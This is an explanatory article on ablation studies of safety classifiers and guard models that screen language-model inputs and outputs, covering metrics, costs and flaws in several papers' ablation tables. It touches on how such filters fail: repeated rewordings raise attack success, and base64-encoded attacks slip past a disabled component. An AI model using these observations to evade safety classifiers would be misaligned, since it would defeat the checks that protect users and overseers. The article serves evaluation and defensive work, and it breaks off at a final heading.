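# Ablation studies of safety classifiers: what they show about added complexity, and how to read their numbers

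## Safety classifiers, ablation studies and the argument that links them

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole exchange with a language model as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use classifiers to check the language model's inputs, outputs or both, and block or review whatever is flagged. An ablation study is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how performance changes. Developers often cite such studies to justify adding a part to a classifier, such as a reasoning step or a second stage. How well the studies justify the addition depends on what the scores measure and on assumptions that papers seldom state.

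### From input to decision

Some safety classifiers screen only prompts. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, checks the user's prompt before it reaches the language model and returns a verdict and a policy category. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) accepts a prompt, a response or both. Besides a safe-or-unsafe label, it can also return whether the response is a refusal, which of 14 harm categories apply, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies (tricks for getting a model to break its rules) the prompt uses.

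A safety classifier's label usually comes from a numerical score. Many safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned or prompted to do the labelling. Meta's Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study in adapting guard models to a local language setting, converts that token's probability, p, into a score, which is p for "unsafe" and 1 − p for "safe". A "safe" with probability 0.7 therefore scores 0.3.

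The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an input. Some systems use more than one threshold. The prompt classifier in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for Bangla, refuses a prompt whose unsafe score is 0.43 or higher. It sends any other prompt to review if no class has a probability above 0.55, and allows the rest. The developers chose these values on 348 development examples to balance missed harm against false alarms. They also keep a second profile that refuses prompts scoring 0.35 or higher. The second profile would refuse a prompt that scores 0.40 and the first would not, although the model is the same.

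### The basic metrics

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, a guard model that compares a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt in learned internal slots instead of writing its reasoning out. One of its tests is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. The error rates in the paper correspond to these counts:

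| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 191 | 9 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 10 | 240 | 250 |
| Total | 201 | 249 | 450 |

All the usual metrics come from these four inner cells, and *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, defines them in the same way:

- Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags: 191/200, or 95.5%. The remainder, 9/200 or 4.5%, is the false-negative rate (FNR).
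- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 10/250, or 4.0%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 191/201, or 95.02%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 95.26%. The same figure follows directly from the counts as 2 × 191 / (2 × 191 + 10 + 9).

F1 does not count the 240 harmless prompts that the classifier correctly passed. Precision and F1 also depend on how many harmful prompts the test contains. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and FPR, were run on 10,000 prompts of which only 100 were harmful. It would flag about 96 of those and 396 harmless ones, so precision would drop to 19% and F1 to 32%. F1 scores from tests with different shares of harmful prompts are therefore not comparable.

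F1 also describes performance at a single threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers all thresholds and measures how well the classifier ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. The two metrics can rank models differently. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC but a lower overall F1 than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model (82.75 against 84.91).

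Attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that get past the classifier. For a fixed list of attacks, each tried once, it equals the FNR. But real attackers can try again. If each rewording had an independent 4.5% chance of passing, at least one of ten rewordings would pass 37% of the time (1 − 0.955¹⁰). Readers therefore need to check whether a paper counts single attempts or requests that were each attempted several times.

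### What developers add, and what it costs

A component is any separable part of a classifier or of its training. The common additions carry quite different costs.

| Added component | Computation and delay | Upkeep | New way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher for every input | More hardware to run and retrain | Slow or missing checks under heavy load |
| Written reasoning step | Grows with each token written | Reasoning examples to collect and check | Faulty reasoning overturns a correct first reading |
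| Second stage, fed by a cheap first one (a cascade) | Low on average, high for the cases passed on | Two models and their thresholds to keep in step | The first stage clears an input that the second would have caught |
| Probe on the protected model's internal activations | Very low | New training whenever the protected model changes | Stale readings after a model update |
| Extra labels with override rules | Low if one pass yields every label | A label scheme and data for each task | One wrong label reverses a correct verdict |
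| Extra loss term | In training only | One more setting to tune | Shifted scores that no longer suit the old threshold |
| Finer policy and more generated data | Mostly in training | Policy text, examples and audits | Labelling errors that the classifier learns |

Figures from Zaratiana and colleagues support the size row. They compared GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters, with six guard models that have between 7 and 27 billion. GLiGuard handled up to 16 times as many inputs in a given time, with delays up to 17 times shorter. Its average F1 on prompts was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger models. Part of the speed difference arises because most guard models generate their verdict token by token, so the delay grows with the length of the output.

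In GLiGuard, an override rule marks a prompt unsafe if the harm task or the jailbreak task returns anything other than "benign", whatever the main safety label was. Because such a rule can only add flags, recall and the FPR can rise but not fall, and F1 may move either way. When Zaratiana and colleagues ablated the rules, the safety label plus the harm rule gave the best average F1, and they used that combination, without the jailbreak rule, for their main results. For responses, another rule changes the verdict to safe when the model detects a refusal, so a harmful answer mistaken for a refusal can get through.

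HaloGuard's complexity is mostly in its data. Its developers wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and generated about 1.26 million prompt records across 46 languages. For each harmful subcategory, they made harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. They also keep attacking the classifier to find new training examples. None of this slows the finished model, whose smaller version has 0.8 billion parameters, but someone has to regenerate and audit the examples when the policy changes.

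### Where ablation comes from

The word "ablation" comes from surgery and physiology. For over two hundred years, starting with early brain experiments, researchers have removed or destroyed selected tissue to learn its function (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*). Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the term to computing in 1975, in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems. Those programs combined several modules, each holding a different kind of knowledge. Even the engineers who built the modules could not tell how much each one contributed, and Newell's method was meant to measure this (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025, *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*).

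Newell required that the system still run, if less well, with a part missing. If removing any part makes the whole system fail, every removal gives the same result and researchers learn nothing about the individual parts. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) makes the same reservation about removing pieces of a system's architecture. A guard model will usually run without its reasoning step, but it returns no verdict without its output layer, so a researcher can at most replace that layer with a cruder one and compare the results.

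Neural networks tend to meet the condition easily. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes their "graceful degradation", a gradual decline in performance as parts fail. This makes ablation practical but its results harder to interpret, because a network that spreads its knowledge over many parts may perform almost as well when any one of them is removed.

Researchers have used the term "ablation" more loosely since Newell. Hütten and colleagues find it applied to experiments that tune settings or remove or swap modules, mostly before training and often to justify a design choice after the fact. Lillian and colleagues thought much of this was more like a search for good parameters than like the biological procedure.

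### The usual argument and its six premises

Papers that defend a component C by ablation typically reason like this:

1. The full classifier scores S.
2. The same classifier without C scores S − d, where d is greater than zero.
3. Therefore the classifier needs C.

The arithmetic in the first two lines may be impeccable. The step to the third line needs six more premises.

1. *The difference is not chance.* A training run depends on its seed, the number that fixes its random choices, and another seed gives a somewhat different classifier. A finite test set adds sampling error: on XSTest, a single harmful prompt is worth half a point of recall. LR-Guard's extended table of error rates comes from one seed. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, lists ablations on one seed at one setting among the common failures.

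2. *The removal was fair.* The designers of DETR, a network that finds objects in images, left out its encoder blocks before training and lost 3.9 points of average precision. They lost more, 8.2 points, by taking predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last. Hütten and colleagues zeroed weights in the finished network, and there the encoder was the most sensitive part: with half of its self-attention weights gone, a measure of box overlap fell by 39 points. The measures and the interventions differ, so the sizes are not comparable, but the ranking of the parts turned round. A network that trains without a part can adapt to its absence, which a finished one cannot. For a safety classifier, fairness also means choosing the threshold afresh after the removal, or d may record nothing more than a shift in the scores.

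3. *The other parts do not stand in for C.* *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents self-repair in language models, where later layers partly make up for one that researchers have disabled. In that case d understates the work C normally does. Two filters that catch the same attacks are a plainer case: take away either and the score hardly moves, take away both and it falls sharply (an interaction, in statistical terms). Retraining can also let the remaining parts take over C's work, and then even a large d from a finished system is weak evidence of need.

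4. *No simpler substitute does as well.* Removing a reasoning step leaves a gap, and d measures the gap. Something much cheaper might fill it. Krishnamachari recommends swapping the component for a simpler or standard alternative, and considers this the most rigorous design wherever a natural counterpart exists.

5. *The test resembles use.* The developers of HaloGuard reviewed its remaining failures and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it seemed to miss were mislabelled in the benchmarks. They were judging their own model, so the finding needs an outside check. If it holds, a component could earn its d by reproducing a benchmark's labelling errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* also warns that freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform, which flatters accuracy compared with real traffic.

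6. *The gain is worth the cost.* The score d is in points of F1, while the costs come in milliseconds, hardware and staff time. Krishnamachari's example is a method that improves the main metric by 3% and multiplies the overhead by ten, which he does not count as a clear win. No ablation table can settle this premise, because the value of a caught prompt depends on what the prompt could have led to.

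### Three claims that look alike

The modest claim is that C contributes in this system. It depends on the first two premises, that the difference is real and that the removal was fair. A careful ablation can establish this claim for the test used.

"C is necessary" means that no version without C would perform as well, including versions nobody has built, such as ones where another part takes over or a simpler one replaces C. In GLiGuard, for example, dropping the jailbreak task's override rule at the point of decision shows that the verdict doesn't need the rule. But the model was still trained on jailbreak labels, and that training may have improved the representation that all its tasks share. Testing this would require retraining the model without those labels.

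Whether a complex classifier is necessary depends on how it compares with other whole designs. If a classifier with three added components scores 90, and 87 whenever any one of them is missing, then all three contribute. But a plain classifier with better training data might also score 90. The three ablations could not reveal this, because each one only removes a single component from the complex system. Krishnamachari writes that ablations are "not proof of design optimality".

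Comparisons between whole systems bear on this last claim more directly, but the systems usually differ in several ways at once. The smaller HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9 over seven benchmarks in its developers' own tests, ahead of open guard models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter version reached 92.0. These results suggest that a guard model doesn't need to be very large. They are much weaker evidence about complexity in general, because the small model was trained on examples that a pipeline produced from those 2,940 subcategories.

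## Removing components from a finished classifier

Developers who ablate a classifier with several components have to decide which combinations to test and how to remove a component. Either decision can affect the result more than the component itself does.

### Which combinations to test

Leave-one-out ablation removes one component at a time from the full system, so it measures what each component adds when all the others are present. Cumulative ablation starts with a bare system and adds components one at a time, so the gain at each step depends on which components are already there. A full factorial design tests every combination. Krishnamachari recommends factorial designs because researchers who vary one factor at a time will miss any benefit that appears only when two factors are combined.

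A full factorial design needs 2ᵏ versions of a system with k components, one for each combination of components present or absent. Leave-one-out and cumulative ablation each need only k + 1. For six components, that is 64 versions compared with 7. Where each version needs its own training run, researchers can use a fractional factorial design instead, which tests a planned subset of the combinations and still allows estimates of some interactions.

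Take an invented classifier with two components, A and B. Its developers reset the threshold for every version so that each one flags 1% of harmless inputs, and then measure recall:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40% | 86% |
| With A | 88% | 90% |

Removing A from the full system lowers recall from 90% to 86%, and removing B lowers it to 88%, so leave-one-out ablation attributes 4 points to A and 2 to B. Adding only A to the bare system raises recall by 48 points, and adding only B raises it by 46. Adding both raises recall by 50 points, but the leave-one-out figures sum to 6 and the gains from adding each one alone sum to 94.

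The gains in a cumulative table would depend on the order in which the developers add the components. If they add A first, A adds 48 points and B adds 2. If they add B first, B adds 46 and A adds 4. A reader who sees only one of these tables might think that the later component is hardly worth having.

The interaction is the joint score minus the two single scores plus the bare score: 90 − 88 − 86 + 40 = −44. A negative interaction is usually a sign of redundancy, but part of this one is unavoidable, because adding gains of 48 and 46 points to the bare score of 40% would give an impossible recall of 134%. Comparing proportional cuts in missed attacks is fairer. A alone cuts the misses from 60% to 12%, and B alone cuts them to 14%. If each made the same proportional cut when the other was present, 2.8% would remain (60 × 12/60 × 14/60) and recall would be 97.2%. Actual recall is 90%, so A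 and B tend to miss the same attacks.

The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, divides the 50 points by averaging each component's gain over every order in which developers could add the components. A gets (48 + 4)/2 = 26 points and B gets (46 + 2)/2 = 24. These averages always add up to the total gain, but they don't show whether the components overlap. Suppose A alone had reached only 42% and B alone 41%, with both still reaching 90%. The Shapley averages would be 25.5 and 24.5, almost the same as before, although each component would now be nearly useless without the other. Leave-one-out ablation would give 49 points for A and 48 for B, and the interaction would be +47.

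A team deciding whether to keep B in the original system should look at the 2 points the system would lose without it. The drop is small because B is redundant next to A, not because B is a weak detector. The team could instead keep B and drop A for a loss of 4 points, but it could not drop both.

### Switching off, retraining and replacing

The easiest way to remove a component is to switch it off at run time, by skipping a stage, setting the component's output to zero or ignoring one of its labels. This requires no new training, but the rest of the classifier was trained with the component present.

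Suppose a fifth of the harmful prompts in the training data are in an encoded form such as base64, and component B catches all of them. Because B leaves few errors on encoded prompts for training to correct, the other components learn little about them. If the developers then switch B off, every encoded attack gets through and recall falls by 20 points. If they retrain without B, the other components might learn to catch three quarters of the encoded attacks, and recall would fall by only 5 points. Switching B off would then overstate how much worse a classifier built without it would be. Switching off a component can also understate its normal contribution, because later layers can make up for the missing component, as *The Hydra Effect* describes.

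Retraining without the component shows how good the classifier would have been without it, which is usually what a designer wants to know. It requires a training run for each version, and the measured difference includes random variation between the two runs.

Developers can also replace the component with a simpler one, for example by swapping a custom loss function for a standard one. This tests whether the specific design matters, whereas removal tests only whether the classifier needs something in that role. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers and classed 59% as modifications and 41% as removals. Many modifications, however, only change a setting rather than substitute a simpler design.

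### A switched-off component in LLaDA-Guard

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, doesn't predict the verdict from the text. It asks which verdict better explains the text. The model hides some of the words, puts the label "safe" or "unsafe" next to the rest, and measures how well it can fill in the hidden words under each label. Its score is

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe),

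and it flags the text when s is above zero. For responses it does the same with the response, while the user's prompt stays visible.

To show that this scoring method matters, the paper compares it with a variant called "Direct". Direct has the same weights, but it reads the whole text and predicts the verdict word, as most guard models do. The full method did better on all five test sets:

| Test set | F1, Direct | F1, full method | Gain in F1 | Gain in AUPRC |
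|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 75.66 | 77.55 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 73.39 | 75.13 | 1.74 | 4.05 |
| XSTest (prompts) | 88.55 | 88.77 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails (responses) | 73.42 | 82.19 | 8.77 | 1.90 |
| XSTest-Response (responses) | 85.14 | 92.81 | 7.67 | 3.94 |
| Average | 79.23 | 83.29 | 4.06 | 2.75 |

Two of these F1 values are corrected from the paper's ablation table, which lists 83.29 for BeaverTails and 85.99 for the average. Those values don't match the differences printed below them. The main results give 82.19 for BeaverTails, which does match and brings the average to 83.29. The paper also describes the 4.06 points as the gain on response datasets, but it is the average gain across all five datasets. The average gain was 8.2 points on the two response datasets and 1.3 on the three prompt datasets.

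The more serious problem is that nobody trained these weights to give direct verdicts. One term of the training loss rewards the model when the correct label explains the text better than the wrong label does, and the other rewards it for filling in hidden words under the correct label. Neither term trains it to predict the label from the text. Direct therefore relies on general abilities from the original LLaDA model and on whatever carries over from training in the opposite direction. Both variants had the same training and differ only in how the developers read a verdict from the finished model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, contrary to the paper's claim.

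A fairer baseline would be the same LLaDA model, fine-tuned on the same 40,000 examples to predict the verdict word. It might well do better than Direct, which would shrink the 4.06-point gap.

The fixed probability threshold of 0.5, used to compute F1 for both variants, may also account for some of the gap. On BeaverTails, the full method gained 8.77 points of F1 but only 1.90 points of AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Direct seems to rank those responses almost as well as the full method does, but to lose much of its F1 because 0.5 is a poor threshold for its scores. The full method also takes more computation because it scores three random maskings under each of two labels, or six in all, while Direct makes one prediction.

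### FlexGuard's six variants

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a guard model that rates the risk of content from 0 to 100, so that strict and permissive platforms can use the same model with different thresholds. They tested it on 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses under strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm.

A larger language model first scores the training examples against a written rubric. A calibration step then moves the scores into the range 0–40 for examples the original dataset labelled safe, and 40–100 for those it labelled unsafe. The guard model learns from these scores through ordinary fine-tuning, then through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The reward has two terms. The first is +1 for the right harm category and −1 for a wrong one. The second falls from 2 to −2 as the predicted score moves away from the target. For a target of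 80, a prediction of 60 receives 1 point and a prediction of 0 receives −2.

The ablation is mostly cumulative. The table gives F1 averaged over the three definitions of harm, with the lowest of the three in brackets:

| Variant | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels only | 64.31 (59.49) | 64.60 (56.17) |
| Random scores that fit the labels | 64.55 (51.87) | 58.52 (46.74) |
| Rubric scores | 66.96 (73.14) | 75.28 (72.75) |
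| Rubric scores with calibration | 77.85 (72.33) | 77.67 (74.09) |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning with the category reward only | 69.69 (59.57) | 65.75 (56.44) |
| Full FlexGuard (both rewards) | 81.78 (78.26) | 80.29 (75.81) |

One of the entries for rubric scores on prompts must be wrong, because the average, 66.96, is lower than all three of the values it averages. The error matters because calibration seems to add 10.9 points in the next row. If the lowest of the three values, 73.14, is correct, the true average was at least that high, and calibration added at most 4.7 points. Calibration added 2.4 points on responses, where the figures are consistent.

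The second row is a control in which the model learns a continuous score, but each target is drawn at random from a range that fits the safe or unsafe label, so the score holds no new information about severity. The result was no better on prompts and 6 points worse on responses. Rubric scores then added 16.8 points on responses. Much of FlexGuard's advantage therefore comes from the information in the scores, and little or none from the 0–100 scale itself. Reinforcement learning added only 3.9 points on prompts and 2.6 on responses, although Ding and colleagues write that it brings the largest additional gains.

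Only the fifth row removes something from the full system. Without the score reward, F1 on prompts falls by 12.1 points, from 81.78 to 69.69. Compared with the same model before any reinforcement learning, training with both rewards raises F1 by 3.9 points, while training with only the category reward lowers it by 8.2. The 12.1-point drop is the difference between these two results. On responses, the gain is 2.6 points and the loss is 11.9, which makes a drop of 14.5.

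This may be because the category reward doesn't depend on the accuracy of the score, although the final decision does depend on the score. Training can then improve the category while the score becomes less accurate. The score reward prevents this, but a developer could also prevent it by leaving out reinforcement learning, which would lower performance on prompts by 3.9 points. The 12.1 points measure how badly the version without the score reward fails, and would be a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning helps.

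Ding and colleagues did not report results for reinforcement learning with the score reward alone, so it's impossible to tell whether the category reward contributes anything. The scores are averages over three runs with different seeds, but the paper doesn't report their spread, so small differences such as the 2.4 points for calibration are hard to judge. For comparison, setting the finished model's thresholds on a small validation set, rather than taking them from the rubric, gained 1.5 points on prompts and 1.6 on responses without further training.

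### Two changes to a probe's training

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a small factorial design and train every version separately. They study a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations. The probe is part of a larger system that Anthropic built to block help with weapons of mass destruction. It produces a new score at each token, so the system can stop a response partway through.

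The training labels, however, apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless words, after which only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss function counts the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and so pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on words that are in fact harmless. The developers made two changes to deal with this and with isolated false alarms:

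- They averaged the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, so that one unusual token can't mark a whole exchange as harmful.
- They weighted the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score there. A position with z = 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3, since e⁶ ≈ 403. The probe can then rate an opening as harmless at almost no penalty, but pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

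The researchers trained probes with neither change, with each change alone and with both, and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the system's defences. Attack success was highest with neither change, lower with either one and lowest with both. A shift in the scores alone can't explain these differences, because the researchers set each version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.

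That ordering makes it likely that both changes help, but it doesn't show how they combine. In both versions of the invented example above, the bare system was worst, each component alone was better and the pair was best, yet the interaction was −44 in one and +47 in the other. Only the sizes of the effects can distinguish these cases. Cunningham and colleagues show the sizes in a chart but give only the order in the text. They don't mention seeds, repeated training or error bars in the text or captions, so it's unclear how much of the gap between one change and two could be chance.

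They also varied the number of layers that the probe reads. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when it read every layer, and more succeeded when it read fewer. Reading every layer adds very little computation. They estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. A sliding window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse. Two other loss functions, which train the probe on its highest score so far, also did worse than the chosen combination. These comparisons involve replacing components rather than removing them, and they support the specific design more directly than the version with neither change does.

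### A grid of 48 guardrail settings

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested all 48 (2⁴ × 3) combinations of settings for five guardrails around Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Four were safety instructions in the system prompt, such as a ban on writing malware, and each could be included or left out. The fifth was a classifier that replaced a response with a standard refusal if the response's harm score reached a threshold. The classifier could be off, "mild" (threshold 0.5) or "strict" (threshold 0.8), so the strict setting blocks less despite its name.

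This is a good case for switching components off at run time, because nobody had trained the language model to rely on these guardrails. Each configuration was tested on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. At about eight seconds per prompt, testing every configuration takes roughly 16 hours of computing.

The paper's main result for the filter comes from the bare system with no added instructions, where the strict filter cut the success rate of malware requests from 48% to 38%. The rest of the grid gives a different picture. The averages below cover 15 of the 16 combinations of instructions:

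| Filter | Malware success, no instructions | Malware success, average |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 48% | 50.1% |
| Strict (0.8 or higher) | 38% | 47.5% |
| Mild (0.5 or higher) | 44% | 43.7% |

On average, the strict filter lowered malware success by 2.7 points rather than 10, and the mild filter lowered it by 6.4. The averages reverse the order of the two filters, and this order is more believable because the mild filter replaces every response that the strict one would, and more. In 4 of the 15 combinations, malware success was higher with the strict filter than with no filter, although a filter that only substitutes refusals should not make responses more harmful. The likely cause is that the language model generates somewhat different responses on each run, and with 50 prompts a single changed verdict moves the rate by 2 points.

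A factorial design exposes and reduces such problems because every configuration helps to estimate every effect. With the filter off, eight configurations included an instruction to refuse role-play tricks and eight did not. Malware success averaged 48.0% with the instruction and 51.8% without it. For the general ban on malware, the averages were 50.8% with the ban and 49.0% without it, so there is no sign that the ban reduced malware success.

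The grid doesn't correct for a bad measure, though. Abdulkadir used the same classifier as filter and judge, and acknowledges that both would share its blind spots. More seriously, the judge may have counted refusals as successful jailbreaks. With the mild filter, about 90% of jailbreaks still counted as successful, although the filter had replaced every response that scored 0.5 or higher with a refusal. Abdulkadir doesn't report a separate threshold for the judge. If that was also 0.5, the remaining "successes" were refusals that the classifier rated as harmful, perhaps because it reads the prompt along with the response.

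### Who chooses what to ablate

A classifier's developers usually choose which of its components to ablate, and they have an interest in showing that each one helps. Peer reviewers often find gaps in the selection. Abramovich and Chechik collected about 22,800 papers submitted between 2023 and 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, together with their reviews. Using a language model, they found that 5,960 of the papers, or about 26%, had at least one review asking for a specific missing ablation. In a sample of 50 such papers, the papers' authors accepted the request as valid in 41 cases and added the experiment to their reply or to a later version.

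The figure covers machine learning in general, not safety classifiers, and reviewers may ask for experiments that turn out to change nothing. In the same study, a language model read the method sections of 21 other papers and proposed 105 ablations, of which 58 matched experiments the authors had already done and only 7 were valuable additions. This is some evidence in the authors' favour, but those papers had all passed peer review, and some had won best-paper awards. The study's models were also better at suggesting removals than sensible replacements, where they often proposed only a change of setting. A short list of additions from a model is therefore weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

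Readers can do a similar check by listing the components in the method section and looking for each one in the ablation table. FlexGuard writes out a rationale along with its score, but none of the six variants removes only the rationale. Results that show no benefit can also be hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on graded scores from another classifier instead of the usual yes-or-no labels. They report in a footnote, without numbers, that the two kinds of label led to similar performance.

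## Retraining with only one thing changed

In a same-base comparison, researchers train two classifiers from the same model on the same data, changing only one component. The written reasoning that many guard models now produce before their verdict is a good test case, because it takes a lot of compute and its benefit is disputed. Developers of reasoning guard models report large gains from it, but a later study that trained the same model with and without reasoning found none.

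### The case for written reasoning

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 127,000 labelled exchanges from four public datasets and had it write reasoning that leads to the correct labels. They then fine-tuned Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write such reasoning, followed by verdicts on whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. In a second stage, they trained the model to prefer the right answers on examples where it had given both right and wrong ones.

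Their ablation includes models that learned the labels without any reasoning. The table gives F1 averaged over the three tasks:

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, one dataset (WildGuard) | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| Reasoning and labels, all four datasets | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| The same, plus the second stage | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

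Between the second and third rows, reasoning adds 6.3 points at 1B, 9.2 at 3B and 15.9 at 8B. The second stage adds at most one more point.

Both rows use the same base model and source datasets, so this is already close to a same-base comparison. But the label-only results are strange. At 8B, adding three datasets lowered F1 on refusals from 87.65 to 56.57, and the 8B model ended up worse overall than the 1B model. Something probably went wrong in training or scoring these baselines. The 1B average for labels only on all four datasets is also wrong. It is given as 74.71, but the three task scores behind it average 72.28.

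A rough correction is to use the better of the two label-only scores for each task. The label-only averages then become 78.9, 80.1 and 80.6, and reasoning adds only 2.1, 1.8 and 2.8 points. This correction favors the label-only side, since no single model reached those averages. Even so, most of the reported gain seems to depend on a weak baseline.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to images, video and audio, but all three versions of the model in its ablation reason. The first had only ordinary fine-tuning. The second added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The third, the full version, also reduced the reward for long answers when the verdict was right. From the first version to the third, the 3B model's F1 rose from 85.34 to 86.20 on prompts and from 71.46 to 72.77 on responses. These gains come from reinforcement learning,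 and the ablation doesn't show whether a model without reasoning would have scored higher or lower than these three.

The length penalty is more informative. It cut the 3B model's average output from 281 tokens to 177, while F1 on prompts stayed the same and F1 on responses rose by 1.3 points. In the 7B model, a similar cut changed the two F1 scores by +0.3 and −0.2 points. So more than a third of the text was unnecessary for the verdict, and the rest may also have been.

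### The same model with and without reasoning

To test this, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of each model on 127,465 examples from GuardReasoner's training data. One learned to write the reasoning and then the verdicts, and the other learned to write only the verdicts. Na trained both for one pass through the data with the same settings, using three seeds for each, and evaluated them with the same 13 test sets and averaging method as GuardReasoner.

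| Model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |
| GuardReasoner-1B, as released | 1.24 billion | 82.05 | – |

On Llama, the two versions differ by 0.07 points, which is well within the variation between seeds, though three seeds may be too few to detect a small real gain. The released GuardReasoner-1B, which was trained for longer and went through the second stage, scored 0.63 points above the verdict-only Llama.

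On T5, an older and much smaller language model, reasoning lowered F1 by 7 points. Na suspects "exposure bias", meaning that the model is trained to continue correct reasoning but in use has to continue its own, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Because the drop may be due to a weakness of T5 itself, Na treats the result only as supporting evidence.

The verdict-only Llama's score also suggests that GuardReasoner's label-only baseline was weak. The verdict-only Llama scored 81.42, while the baseline, which Liu and colleagues trained from the same model on nearly the same examples, scored 74.71. Different scoring code is unlikely to explain the gap, because the released GuardReasoner-1B scores about the same with Na's code (82.05) as in the original paper's main results (81.75).

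ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that reads the whole input at once and generates no text. Na's version, LeanGuard, returns all three verdicts in a single pass. It reached 81.43 with a quarter of the training data, and it matched GuardReasoner-1B when limited to 512 tokens per input. ModernBERT was originally trained more recently than the other models, so its lead over Llama could have several causes. Na claims only that a small single-pass classifier is sufficient on these tests.

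LeanGuard still scored 80.56 after Na deliberately corrupted 30% of its training labels. Na uses this result to argue that a reasoning guard model is not the more robust choice. But the experiment can't settle that question, because it compares LeanGuard with a verdict-only T5, not with a reasoning model trained on the corrupted labels.

### Confounds that remain

A confound is a second difference between two systems that could also explain a gap in their scores. Using the same base model for both versions rules out architecture, size and original training as explanations, and using the same examples rules out most differences in data. Sharing only the base model is not enough. GuardReasoner-8B and Meta's Llama Guard 3 both started from Llama 3.1 8B, and GuardReasoner scored 20.8 points higher, but they had different training data, which could also explain the gap.

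Both versions in Na's comparison made one pass through the data, but a model may need longer to learn to reason than to learn a label. GuardReasoner's first stage made three passes, but it processed 384 examples per update, while Na's models processed 16. GuardReasoner therefore had about 1,000 updates, compared with about 8,000 in Na's training, so Na's reasoning model was not clearly undertrained. Testing whether longer training helps reasoning in particular would require giving the verdict-only Llama the same longer training.

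Na also trained the larger models, apparently including the 1B Llama, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA may work better for a simple labelling task than for learning to write sound reasoning, which Liu and colleagues trained by updating every weight.

Both versions of a model used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. The comparison may be unfair because the best learning rate could well differ between the versions. In GuardReasoner's efficiency tests, the 1B model wrote about 254 tokens per query with reasoning and 19 without. If the training loss is an average over output tokens, as is common, the verdict makes up the whole loss in the version without reasoning and about 8% of it in the version with reasoning.

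The benchmarks may also be too easy for reasoning to help, which Na offers as one explanation of the result. Six of the 13 test sets, with about two thirds of the test items, come from the same four datasets as the training examples. *RSafe* (2025), which presents another reasoning guard model, predicts that reasoning will help most with new categories of harm and under attack. These benchmarks are a poor test of that prediction.

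The study is a single-author preprint, and its conclusion goes slightly beyond its evidence. Na concludes that reasoning brings no measurable gain at either 1B or 3B, but he trained no verdict-only 3B model. The 3B evidence is that the released GuardReasoner-3B scored 82.50, below the ModernBERT encoder, which has a different architecture.

### Whether the reasoning changes the verdict

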